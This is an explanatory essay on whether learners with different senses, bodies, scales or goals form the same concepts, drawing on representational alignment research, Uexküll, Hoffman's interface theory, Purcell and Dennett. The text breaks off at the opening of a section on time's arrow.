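# Do machines form human-like concepts when their experience differs from ours?

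## What it means for two minds to share a concept

A concept is a way of grouping things, such as "dog", or a variable for describing them, such as "temperature", that a mind or a machine uses to predict, reason or act. Most people form roughly the same concept of a dog, perhaps because they have similar eyes and hands and meet similar dogs. Machines that learn from text, photographs or sensor readings have a different kind of contact with the world. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree over whether such machines form the same concepts as people.

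John Locke considered whether anyone could find out that two people experience the same colour differently. Psychologists later asked whether speakers of different languages, or children and adults, represent the world differently. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces this history and extends the question from people to machines, which are convenient to study because researchers can read their internal states directly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), researchers began comparing the internal representations of separately trained networks in the mid-2010s and often found them similar, though far from identical.

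### One mug, two observers

A person looks at a mug of hot coffee on a kitchen table while a heat camera on the ceiling sends pictures of it to a computer program, which learns from them. The person sees the light reflected off the glaze, which shows the mug's colour, its printed pattern and the shape of its handle. The camera detects the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so its pictures show a bright band up to the level of the coffee, a duller handle and almost none of the pattern. If someone lifts the mug away, the camera can detect a warm ring on the table for a while, but the person cannot see it.

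A representation is the internal state that a system uses to stand for an input. In a person it is a pattern of brain activity, and in a program it is a list of numbers.

The person works out how hot the coffee is in the middle of the mug from the steam, and the program works it out from the glow of the outer wall. Neither observes that temperature directly. Statisticians call a quantity that a learner posits in this way to explain its observations a latent variable. Two learners with no sense in common can therefore arrive at the same latent variable from different evidence.

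A learner's world-model is the whole set of variables and relations it uses to predict its surroundings. The person's world-model covers how coffee cools, what happens to mugs near the edge of tables, and which flatmate owns this one. The program's may cover cooling and warm rings but not ownership. An ontology is the list of kinds of things and properties that exist according to a world-model, and the two observers' ontologies could differ a good deal. Once the mug has cooled to room temperature, it almost disappears from the heat pictures. A program that only has to forecast the next picture might need only an ontology of warm patches that appear, fade and vanish, with no entry for a mug that is still there when cold.

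This is a broad use of the word "concept", and philosophers have narrower ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views. The first, the default in cognitive science, is that concepts are mental representations. The second is that they are abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from non-cats and draw inferences about cats. The third is that they are abstract objects, the meanings of words, which different people may represent differently. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, takes the first view and adds that a concept must be usable as a recombinable part of deliberate conscious thought. On this account, an English speaker can hear "r" and "l" as different sounds without needing a concept of either. Whether any machine meets Shea's condition is a separate dispute, which the broad sense leaves open.

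Shea also distinguishes a concept from its associated conceptions, the information a thinker uses to categorise a thing and reason about it. Someone who believes arthritis can occur in muscle has a mistaken conception, but their concept still refers to inflammation of the joints. A doctor can correct the mistake because both are talking about the same disease. So two people's concepts may refer to the same thing even if the people differ in nearly everything they associate with it. Different concepts can also refer to the same thing, as when Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, both of which are Venus.

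### How a network comes by its representations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. For each of a very large number of examples, a training procedure measures the error in the output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The task may be to classify an object as a mug or a bowl, or to predict the next word or the next heat picture. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should record, but the output can depend only on what they pass on, so training tends to make them preserve the distinctions that matter for the answer. A program that forecasts heat pictures will do better if some combination of its numbers rises and falls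 with the heat left in the coffee, so training favours weights that produce such a combination.

Researchers usually inspect a network's representation of something by recording how active each unit in a single layer is. They treat that list of values as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and count two representations as similar if their arrows point in similar directions. In a language model, the arrow for "dog" is relatively close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses", according to Quanta Magazine.

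Training scores only a network's output, so networks can produce the same output through different internal computations. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite research in which different random starting weights alone led networks to form different representations. A difference between two machines' representations is therefore weak evidence about their experience unless we know how much machines with the same experience differ.

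### What goes into a perspective

A learner's perspective is whatever is particular to its access to the world, and it has at least five parts that can vary separately. The most obvious is its senses, since the person sees reflected light and the program detects emitted heat. The learner's body and the actions it can take also matter. A mug's handle is important to a creature with fingers, but a robot that lifts crockery by suction has more use for a category of smooth, flat surfaces. The program on the ceiling cannot lift a mug to find out whether it is full.

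Scale covers both size and time. Coffee cools in about half an hour. If a program received one picture each night, every mug in its pictures would be at room temperature, and it would have no reason to form the concept of a hot drink. A program that received ten thousand pictures a second and kept only the last few would have hardly any change to explain.

Learners can also differ in the data they happen to encounter. Two identical cameras in two kitchens will record different habits, and if one family always serves coffee in tall mugs, a mug's height will help predict its heat in that kitchen but not necessarily in the other. The last difference is in their goals, which affect how they group objects. A mug belongs with bowls and glasses for washing up, but with a vacuum flask for carrying a drink to work.

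Muttenthaler and colleagues give a similar list of influences on representations (exposure to stimuli, tasks and goals) but add architecture, which has more to do with how the learner is built than with its access to the world. An experiment meant to show the effect of experience has to hold architecture fixed, which is impossible when comparing a person with a machine.

### Three tests of sameness

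The strictest test would require identical concepts, and hardly any two people would pass it. On the "conceptual web" account of meaning, a concept gets its meaning from its links to other concepts. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, imagine Joan, who believes that mushrooms grow from spores, and John, who believes that they grow from seeds, so their concepts of a mushroom have different links. Since no two people have quite the same links, it seems to follow that no two people have the same concept of anything. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used this consequence to argue against the account. Fodor also argued that requiring only similar concepts doesn't avoid the problem. To say that two people's concepts of George Washington are similar because they share many beliefs about him, we must already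 be able to say when two people have the same belief, which is what needed explaining.

Goldstone and Rogosky propose that shared concepts must correspond but need not be identical. Two concepts correspond if they play equivalent roles in their own systems. John's concept of an alligator resembles Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two do not correspond, because John's concept of a crocodile plays a role closer to that of Joan's. "Equivalent roles" can mean several things, and three of these meanings are easy to confuse.

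**Sorting.** Two learners pass the sorting test if they group the same things together. This is close to the view of concepts as abilities, and everyday conversation may need little more. In an example from *Concept Alignment* (2024), two people understand each other when they use the word "apple", though one thinks of a red, sweet fruit and the other of a green, tart one. But we can learn little from how learners sort about what goes on inside them. Muttenthaler and colleagues draw a comparison with quicksort and bubblesort, two computer procedures that put a list in the same order by quite different steps.

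To share **similarity structure**, two learners must agree on which things are close to which, such as whether a dog is more like a cat or a wolf. Each distance lies within one learner, so the two need not have any sense or internal code in common. Researchers have many numerical measures of the match, and the choice of measure can change the result. Goldstone and Rogosky wrote a program that pairs up the concepts of two systems using only these distances. If one item lies 7 units from one neighbour and 9 from another, the program looks for an item in the other system with nearly the same distances to its own neighbours, and each pairing helps to determine the rest. With a random distortion of 0.3% between the systems, it paired every item correctly in fewer than half of the runs with three items and in 92% of the runs with fifteen. More concepts made the matching easier because each one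 adds constraints on the others.

That partly answers Fodor, since the program needs no shared beliefs as input, though it does need distances on a common scale. In these simulations, the second system was a distorted copy of the first, which guaranteed that a correct pairing existed. There may be no correct pairing for learners with different senses.

**Translation.** Two learners pass the translation test if each one's concepts can be computed from the other's. If the first learner represents a thing *x* by the state *f*(*x*) and the second by *g*(*x*), then a translation from the first to the second is a rule *h* such that *g*(*x*) = *h*(*f*(*x*)) for every *x* in question. Such a rule exists exactly when the second learner never distinguishes two things that the first represents by the same state. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* treats the question of which mental contents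 can pass from one mind to another at all as the central matter of semantics.

The tests can give conflicting results, as an example with four mugs shows. Suppose a household tends to serve hot drinks in dark mugs, and two programs learn to predict whether the drinker will blow on the drink before sipping. One program uses heat images. It represents each mug by the temperature of its outer wall and predicts blowing above 40°C. The other uses photographs. It represents each mug by the darkness of its glaze, on a scale from 0 to 100, and predicts blowing above 50.

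| Mug | Wall temperature (°C) | Darkness of glaze | Prediction of both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 70 | 60 | blows |
| Tea | 45 | 90 | blows |
| Cocoa, left to cool | 35 | 10 | does not blow |
| Iced water | 10 | 40 | does not blow |

The programs sort the mugs identically, but their similarity structures are nearly opposite. The tea and the cooled cocoa are the closest pair by temperature, 10 degrees apart, but the most distant pair by darkness. The reverse is true of the coffee and the iced water.

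It is just as easy to build two programs whose similarity structures match perfectly but which group drinks differently. For example, two programs could receive the same temperatures, with one predicting when an adult will blow on a drink (above 40°C) and the other predicting when a parent will move a mug out of a toddler's reach (above 30°C). Each can compute the other's temperatures, but they put cocoa at 35°C in different groups.

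Four pairs (70 to 60, 45 to 90 and so on) are enough to translate between the heat program and the photograph program for every case in the table, because each temperature there goes with a single darkness. The translation fails when someone pours iced water into a black mug, giving a wall temperature of 10°C and a darkness of 95. Now 10°C would have to translate into both 40 and 95, and no rule can do that. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly warn that in the high-dimensional spaces of real networks, a flexible enough rule can probably map almost any set of representations onto any other. A translation is therefore evidence of a shared concept only if it also works on cases that weren't used to build it.

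Translation may also work in only one direction. A program that stores temperatures can supply the labels "hot" and "not hot" to a program that stores only those labels, but no one can recover 70°C from "hot". *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) models such losses by treating an agent's concepts as lists of numbers and communication as a map from one agent's space to another's. A concept that rests on dimensions the receiver lacks falls into the map's null space, which means the map sends it to zero and it is lost. The paper illustrates this with a philosopher and an engineer, and predicts that ideas common to both will survive translation while professional jargon mostly will not. The same software turned both characters' sentences into numbers, so the illustration clarifies the mechanism but is not evidence about learners whose experience really differs.

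If two learners' distances match exactly for every pair of items, then translation is possible in both directions on those items, because any items that one learner merges are at distance zero for both, so the other must merge them too. The four mugs show that translation can also be possible in both directions when the distances don't match.

None of the three tests settles what a concept refers to. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks, feels and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, a thought experiment retold by Shea and by Goldstone and Rogosky. A person on Earth and an exact double on that planet would pass all three tests, but Putnam holds that they mean different things by "water".

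### Two questions

Whether different experience yields different concepts may depend on the test. Learners with different senses could sort things into the same categories and still disagree about which ones are similar. The answer may also depend on which part of the learners' perspective differs, since a change of goals may not have the same effect as a change of senses.

Whether two different concepts are equally good can depend on which cases are tested and what the concepts are for. The heat program and the photograph program predict equally well on the original four mugs, but only because of a habit of the household. The black mug of iced water separates them, because the photograph program wrongly expects the drinker to blow on it. No such test can decide between the grouping that suits washing up and the one that suits carrying a drink to work, at least until someone says what the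 grouping is for. Calling those two groupings "equally good" or "equally valid" can mean several different things.

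## Different senses and bodies

Jakob von Uexküll, an Estonian-German biologist, argued in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) that each kind of animal lives in its own world. He called this world the animal's *Umwelt*, the ordinary German word for "environment", and used the term to mean everything the animal perceives and everything it brings about by acting. In an older translation of the book, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, he asks the reader to picture a meadow and imagine a soap bubble around each creature, filled with the perceptions that it alone has.

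### The tick and the bee

Uexküll's best-known example is a female tick waiting on a twig for a mammal to pass. She is blind and deaf, and found her way up the twig only because her skin is sensitive to light. From then on, three signals control what she does.

| Signal | What the tick does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Smell of butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off | Lets go of the twig | She lands on hair |
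| Touch of hair | Runs about | She reaches bare skin |
| Warmth of bare skin | Bores in and drinks | She drops off, lays her eggs and dies |

Each of the tick's actions ends the signal that triggered it and brings on the next. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and climbs back up. She cannot tell a dog, a deer and a laboratory dish apart. In experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any liquid of the right temperature. Uexküll did not consider this limited perception a defect, because a tick with only three signals to follow acts with great certainty.

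Later biologists corrected parts of the story. Ticks usually grab an animal that brushes past them instead of dropping onto it, and they also respond to the carbon dioxide in its breath. Even so, they respond to very few signals.

Other animals detect things that people cannot. Human eyes respond to light with wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres. In his introduction to the 2010 translation of Uexküll's book, Dorion Sagan notes that many pollinating insects find flowers by markings in the ultraviolet, below 400 nanometres. The petals of a black-eyed Susan look plain yellow to us, but an ultraviolet photograph shows a dark ring around the centre of the flower and a bright ring outside it. A honeybee can see this pattern, though it sees red poorly or not at all. Neither creature's colours can be computed from the other's. If two flowers are the same yellow and differ only in the ultraviolet,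 no rule could recover the difference the bee sees from what a person sees.

### The argument from embodiment

Several writers have drawn larger conclusions from differences like these. Put together, their claims form an argument that creatures with different bodies have different and equally valid views of the world:

1. Creatures build their concepts from what they perceive and what they do.
2. Creatures with different bodies perceive and do different things.
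3. So their concepts differ.
4. No creature's body gives it a privileged view of the world.
5. So their different world-views are equally valid.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that concepts come from perception and action. In *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), they imagine stationary, spherical beings that float in some medium and perceive equally well in every direction. They say these beings would have no concepts of front and back, which people have because human bodies have fronts and backs. In their earlier book *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), they applied the idea to abstract concepts. English speakers describe good moods as "up" and bad moods as "down", which Lakoff and Johnson connect with the way people stand upright when happy and droop when sad.

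The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what something offers an animal, for good or ill. What a thing affords depends on the animal's body. A pond's surface affords walking to a water strider but not to a person. A ledge affords sitting if it is about knee-high to the sitter, so an adult's seat may be a barrier to a toddler.

Of the argument's three sources, Uexküll comes closest to making the whole argument, and the other two would not accept its conclusion. Uexküll held that all animals fit into their environments "to the same degree of perfection", simple animals into simple environments and complex animals into complex ones. He also called the idea of a single world containing all living things an illusion. Gibson disagreed, insisting that all animals live in one world. Lakoff and Johnson call their position "embodied realism" and reject extreme relativism.

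### Concepts beyond the senses

People can form concepts of things they cannot sense. They acquired the concept of ultraviolet light in 1801, when the German physicist Johann Ritter placed silver chloride, which darkens in light, across the spectrum from a prism. It darkened fastest just beyond the violet end, where he could see no light, so he inferred that there must be invisible rays.

The concept of ultrasound has a similar history. In the 1790s the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still avoid obstacles but bats with blocked ears could not, although he could hear no sound guiding them. In 1938 the zoologist Donald Griffin picked up bats' cries with a detector for high-frequency sound. Their calls can reach about 100,000 cycles per second, roughly five times the highest pitch that people can hear.

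Uexküll called telescopes and microphones "perception tools" and treated them as aids to the senses. But when Ritter used silver chloride to detect ultraviolet light, he saw only a dark patch and had to infer the light from it.

A defender of the argument can answer that Ritter still had to look at the patch, and that people still think of ultraviolet as light "beyond violet", extending a concept they got from seeing. This seems right, and it shows that perception supplies the evidence for our concepts and often the starting material too. But that isn't enough for the argument, because learners who start from different evidence can arrive at the same concept, as the person and the heat camera did with the temperature of the coffee. With an ultraviolet camera, a person can sort flowers by the same markings as a bee. People born blind, who talk about colours without having seen any, are another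 test of how much a concept depends on the senses.

The answer is similar for affordances. An adult and a toddler who each look for "something I can sit on" will choose different ledges, but both could be following the same rule, which compares the height of the ledge with the length of the sitter's legs. An adult buying a chair for a toddler can easily work out which chairs the toddler can sit on.

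The argument is stronger for creatures that have no instruments and little capacity for inference. A tick cannot find out that mammals have colours. But this difference between ticks and people also counts against the claim that no view is privileged. A biologist with a thermometer and a chemical test can work out which of the tick's three signals any object would give off, and so predict that the tick will drink from the dish. No one could tell a dog from a deer from the three signals alone. Uexküll describes an animal's environment as a piece cut out of its surroundings, which he says are simply the human environment. He explains what the tick's world contains using facts about skin glands and butyric acid that no tick could discover.

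The biologist's advantage comes from instruments and reasoning rather than from human eyes and ears, which bees and bats outdo in some respects. A creature with a very different body might also develop instruments and reasoning.

If every animal is perfectly fitted to its way of life, then each one's view of the world serves it equally well, but one view can still cover far more than another or contain fewer mistakes. The tick's three signals serve it well in the woods but badly in a laboratory. The tick example can't settle the relativist question of whether two accurate and complete views could contradict each other and both be right.

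### Bats and lions

A bat can find a moth in the dark by listening for the echo of its own cry. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second. If the echo arrives a hundredth of a second after the cry, the sound has travelled 3.4 metres there and back, so the moth is 1.7 metres away. A person with a microphone and a timer can work out the same distance.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) that no amount of such knowledge would tell the person what the bat's experience is like. Imagining oneself hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in one's mouth doesn't help, he said, because it shows only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does.

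This does not by itself support the argument from embodiment, because Nagel separates the character of an experience from the things it gives information about. He writes that a Martian scientist with no sense of sight could never understand the human concept of a rainbow or the place rainbows have in human experience, but could understand the rainbow as a physical phenomenon. In the same way, the bat and the person with the timer can both know where the moth is, however different their experiences are.

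Nagel counts the visual experience as part of the human concept of a rainbow. By that definition, bats and people have different concepts of almost everything. Locke's two people who see the same colour differently might also have different concepts, and none of the three tests of sameness would reveal the difference. If a concept is instead something a creature uses to predict, reason or act, a difference in experience matters only when it changes what the creature can do with the concept.

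Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Philosophers disagree about what he meant. Some take him to mean that words get their meaning from shared activities, and that a lion's life is too unlike ours for its words to mean anything to us. Others point to the lines just before the remark, about a traveller in a strange country who has mastered the language and still cannot make sense of the people. On this reading, we might translate the lion's sentences and still not understand the lion. Only the first reading would support the argument from embodiment, and it faces the objection that lions eat, sleep, fight and look after their young, which would give a translator somewhere to start. Wittgenstein offers no argument for the remark, so it adds little evidence either way.

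### The interface theory

All of this assumes that bats and people both get information about real moths at real distances. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, denies this. In a contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), he wrote that space, time and physical objects are a "species-specific adaptation, not an insight". He says we should take our perceptions seriously, since they keep us away from cliffs and snakes, but not literally. He compares perception to the desktop on a computer screen. Two files may appear in the same folder while the computer stores them in different places, and the user is better off not seeing the details.

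Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues explain Hoffman's theory with an imaginary frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools (*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, 2022). The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. A frog that perceived salinity accurately would perceive a very fresh pool and a very salty one differently. But the two are equally bad for eggs, so on Hoffman's theory evolution would produce a frog that perceives how good the water is for eggs rather than how salty it is, and both pools would seem the same to it. The general reason, according to Hoffman and Singh (2012), is that fitness depends on the organism, its current state and what it is doing, as well as on the world.

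Hoffman and his colleagues first supported the theory with simulations and later with a proof. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) sets up a game in which two organisms compete for territories. One chooses a territory and collects its fitness payoff, and then the other chooses from those that remain. Each observes the territories only through signals, and several different states of the world can produce the same signal.

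The organisms differ only in how they choose a signal. A "Truth" organism finds the most probable state of the world behind each signal and picks the signal whose state has the highest payoff. A "Fitness-only" organism calculates the average payoff behind each signal, weighting every possible state by its probability, and picks the signal with the highest average.

The paper illustrates the difference with three foods and two signals, which could be smells.

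| Food | Share of all food | Payoff | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Medium | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Poor | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Smell A most likely comes from the medium food and smell B from the poor food, so the Truth player chooses A, which has an average payoff of 5. But smell B comes from the rich food one time in five, compared with one time in thirteen for smell A, which raises B's average payoff to 6.6. The Fitness-only player chooses B and does better, and over many generations its descendants take over.

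The theorem generalises the example to *n* possible signals. Across all possible payoffs and all possible probabilities for the states of the world, the chance that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This minimum is a third for four signals, 78% for ten and 98% for a hundred. The proof estimates how often the two players would rank the same territory first, because Fitness-only wins outright in all other cases. Prakash and colleagues think the result supports the philosopher Anthony Chemero's view that different animals perceive in conflicting ways, each suited to guiding the animal that uses it.

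### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is narrower than its name suggests, because it compares two ways of using the same information and does not show that accurate senses lose to inaccurate ones. Both players receive the same signals and assign the same probabilities to the states of the world that could have produced them, but the Truth player then ignores every state except the most probable one. Someone who refuses insurance because their house will most probably not burn down makes the same kind of mistake, however accurately they see the house. If every state of the world produced its own signal, each signal would identify one state, and the two players would always choose alike.

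Prakash and colleagues reply that they gave both players the same information to make the competition fair, and that the result undermines the idea of perception as inference about an objective world. The published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) makes the conditional claim that, if perception involves such inference, aiming at fitness beats aiming at truth. But the Fitness-only player also makes inferences about the world, since it needs the probability of every state to calculate its averages.

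The proof also treats every pattern of payoffs as possible, including ones in which payoffs jump randomly as the amount of a resource changes. In nature, though, similar amounts of salt or water usually have similar effects.

The simulations do bear on the accuracy of the senses, because the perceptions themselves evolve in them. Hoffman also gives a real example, which Shermer (2015) retells. Males of one Australian jewel beetle species try to mate with discarded beer bottles, which are large, shiny, brown and dimpled like the females. The males stay on the bottles until heat, hunger or ants kill them. Their rule for finding females worked until people began throwing bottles away. The example shows that evolution can produce a perceptual shortcut, and that the shortcut can be disastrous when the surroundings change. Shermer doubts the theory partly because he cannot see why more accurate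 perception would not be an advantage.

The psychologist Barton Anderson described one way that perceiving the world's actual properties would be an advantage, in a 2015 objection summarised in Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth*. An animal often has to correct a problem as well as notice it. A frog that perceives only that the water is bad cannot tell whether to look for saltier or fresher water. It has to perceive the salinity itself.

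### Many goals, one set of senses

Berke and colleagues give the frog a second goal. Suppose it also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water. The very fresh pool and the very salty pool are still equally bad for eggs, but the fresh one is now good for food, so a frog that perceives them as the same can't tell which one to feed in.

Berke and colleagues tested the idea with simulations modelled on Hoffman's. A resource comes in eleven amounts, and each agent perceives every amount as either red or green. They call an agent's perception accurate if it preserves order, meaning that all the red amounts are smaller than all the green ones, or the reverse. An agent that sees amounts 1 to 5 as red and the rest as green is accurate, but one that sees the middle amounts as green and both extremes as red is not. In each round, the agent knows its task and chooses the colour with the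 better average payoff for that task. The colour it sees for each amount stays the same across tasks. After 100 rounds, agents reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional random changes to the colours they see. Each simulation ran for 1,500 generations.

With a single task, accurate perception became the most common kind in only 8% of the simulations, much as Hoffman had found. That rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. A creature may not need that many tasks if they differ enough, because the randomly generated ones were often similar. In a second set of simulations, with only two tasks, accurate perception became the most common kind every time the tasks' payoffs hardly overlapped, and 91% of the time when they overlapped by about half.

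A supporter of Hoffman could say that perception changes with the goal, so an apple looks different to someone who wants to eat it than to someone who wants to throw it. Berke and colleagues reply that perception does not seem to work this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists still disagree about how far goals can affect perception, and that their conclusion depends on the answer. Prakash and colleagues claim that their theorem also holds when payoffs change from moment to moment. But to recalculate its averages for a new goal, a Fitness-only player would need to have kept the probabilities of the states of the world.

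These simulations use a weak standard of accuracy. An agent that perceives only "less" and "more" counts as accurate, and the results don't show that space or physical objects are as we perceive them. Berke and colleagues also accept that the interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as dung beetles.

Dalla Riva gives the idea a mathematical form. If a creature has to use the same perceptions for all its tasks, selection favours keeping the distinctions that those tasks require. Perceiving two states of the world as the same causes no loss if they have the same value in every task. Otherwise the loss depends on the average squared difference between their values. Suppose that a fresh pool and a salty pool are equally common and each is worth 2 for laying eggs, but the fresh one is worth 9 for food and the salty one 1. If a frog cannot tell them apart, its best guess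 for the food value of either pool is 5. That guess is always wrong by 4, a squared error of 16. The error for eggs is zero, so if the two tasks are equally frequent, the average loss is 8. If the frog used the pools only for laying eggs, the loss would be zero.

Some distinctions matter so little that selection may not preserve them. In Dalla Riva's simulations, agents had enough perceptions to tell all eleven states apart and faced fifty tasks in each generation. When the tasks separated the states clearly, about 65% of the agents came to distinguish every state. In four of the six task families he tried, almost none did, because confusing certain states did them little harm.

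This suggests a more modest version of Uexküll's idea. Creatures with different bodies have different tasks, so they should come to draw different distinctions, and a creature that takes on new tasks should need finer ones. A tick can perceive a dog's warmth accurately while missing nearly everything a person notices about the dog.

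## Different sizes and speeds

Two creatures with the same senses could still need different concepts if one were a million times smaller than the other, or lived a million times faster. A person who leans on a bicycle pump feels a steady push from the air inside. The push comes from a vast number of molecules hitting the piston, each with an impact far too weak to feel. A smoke particle in the same pump is knocked about by individual molecules. "Pressure" is a good summary of the air for the person, but knowing it helps very little in predicting where the smoke particle will go next.

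Coarse-graining a system means describing it by a few summary quantities and ignoring the finer detail. Suppose ten balls move around in a box and an observer records only how many are in the left half. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to distribute the balls between the halves, and the observer's count sorts them into eleven groups. The group with no balls on the left contains one arrangement, and the group with five contains 252. In *Observer Theory* (2023), the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram regards this kind of grouping as the essence of observing. He adds that an observer that treated all states alike would learn nothing.

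An observer's size affects which summaries are reliable. When many independent hits add up, the random variation relative to their total shrinks with the square root of their number. The total of a hundred hits varies by about 10%, and that of a trillion by about one part in a million, so the push on a large piston is steadier than the push on a small one. Speed has a similar effect. A gauge fast enough to register a few hits at a time would give readings that vary widely, even on a large piston.

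Memory matters because an observer has to store whatever it distinguishes. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) borrows an example from William Wimsatt. A bird hunts insects one at a time and has to keep track of each. An anteater feeds on a whole area of ants, so if it had a word for "ant", the word would be uncountable, like our "porridge". Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, notes that human languages tend to have perhaps 30,000 common words, and asks whether a bigger brain could handle millions.

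### A swimming bacterium

The physicist Edward Purcell described an extreme case in *Life at Low Reynolds Number* (1977). The Reynolds number compares a moving body's inertia, which keeps it going, with the fluid's viscosity, which stops it. It equals the body's speed times its length, divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity, which is viscosity divided by density. Water's kinematic viscosity is about one millionth of a square metre per second.

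| Swimmer | Length | Speed | Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.8 m | 1 m per second | 1,800,000 |
| Bacterium | 0.000002 m | 0.00003 m per second | 0.00006 |

The person's Reynolds number is thirty billion times the bacterium's. *Low Reynolds number flows* (2018) gives figures for other swimmers, based on the biologist Steven Vogel's, including 300 million for a large whale, 300 for a copepod (a tiny crustacean) in a burst of speed, and 0.03 for a sea urchin's sperm.

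A swimmer who pushes off from the wall of a pool can glide for several metres. According to Purcell, a bacterium pushed along at its usual speed and then released would coast for about 0.1 ångström, roughly a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom, and take about 0.6 microseconds to slow down. He suggests imagining a man in a swimming pool full of molasses who may not move any part of his body faster than a centimetre a minute.

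Newton's second law explains the figures. At this scale, drag is proportional to speed, so a body of mass *m* that something pushes with force *F* obeys

*m* × (change in speed per second) = *F* − *γ* × speed

where *γ* depends on the body's size and shape and on the fluid. Once the push stops, the speed falls by a factor of about 2.7 in every period of *m*/*γ* seconds. A ball's mass grows with the cube of its radius but its drag only with the radius, so this period grows with the square of the radius. For a ball as dense as water and one micrometre in radius, it is about 0.2 microseconds. After 0.6 microseconds the ball has lost more than nine-tenths of its speed.

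An imaginary physicist the size of a bacterium could ignore the left-hand side of the equation and use a simpler rule, that speed equals force divided by *γ*. At that scale, things move only while something pushes them, much as Aristotle thought. A concept of inertia would improve the physicist's predictions by less than the width of an atom. As Purcell put it, a body's motion at this scale is determined by the forces on it at that moment and "by nothing in the past". The difference between a fast stroke and a slow one, which matters a lot to a human swimmer, would also lose its importance. A scallop swims by opening its shell slowly and snapping it shut, but at a bacterium's scale the two movements would cancel out exactly, whatever their speeds.

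The tiny physicist would need the concept of inertia to predict how bigger things, such as whales, move. It would also need the concept if it were fast enough to follow events lasting a tenth of a microsecond, because it would then see bacteria coast. So the concept's usefulness depends on the size and speed of what a learner is trying to predict. The learner's own size matters mainly because creatures mostly need to predict things on their own scale.

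### When a pattern is real

The rule without inertia is useful to the tiny physicist, but usefulness might not be enough to show that it describes something real. Dennett proposes a test based on compression. He printed six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots, using a program that drew five black bars and then added random errors. Transmitting the colour of every dot takes 900 bits (yes-or-no answers). If only a few dots are wrong, giving the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if there is a description shorter than the full list of dots, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

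The saving shrinks as the errors increase. It takes about 10 bits to pick out one dot from 900, so listing nine errors takes about 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them this way would take over 2,000 bits, but a more efficient code could describe them in about 730. If half are wrong, no code can use fewer than 900 bits on average, so the bars no longer exist by Dennett's test.

The test does not depend on anyone's eyesight. People see the bars at once in the printed pictures but would probably miss them if the same data appeared as a string of letters and digits. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss, and Dennett says these would have been there all along.

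Dennett also imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a lot of errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do much harder calculations. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real and that the two men need not be disagreeing. Brown's pattern is still more accurate, however. Jones's advantage comes from his easier calculations, and it would disappear if both men had fast computers.

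Dennett's test admits a great many patterns because data can be divided into pattern and noise in endless ways. Whether something passes also depends on what a description has to preserve. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that a particular run of coin tosses can't be compressed, but its statistics are easy to reproduce by tossing another coin. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism, and proposes asking instead how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to interpret it that way.

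The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross made the test stricter in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). A real pattern must also support predictions about cases beyond the data, and it must do something that no other real pattern could do for any physically possible observer. They also claim that what exists is relative to scale, so that there are no cats at the scale of quantum physics and no mountains at the scale of astrophysics.

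Ladyman and Ross mean that a claim about what exists is incomplete until we specify a scale, just as a claim about how fast a train is moving is incomplete until we say relative to what. This is stronger than the plausible claim that nobody measuring single electrons would find a use for the concept of a cat, which allows cats to exist without qualification. Scale-relative existence gives us different ontologies, but "there are cats" at one scale would not contradict "there are no cats" at another.

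### The direction of time

In *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (2015), the physicist Carlo Rovelli applies coarse-graining to the difference between past and future, which seems much less dependent on the observer than cats or mountains do.

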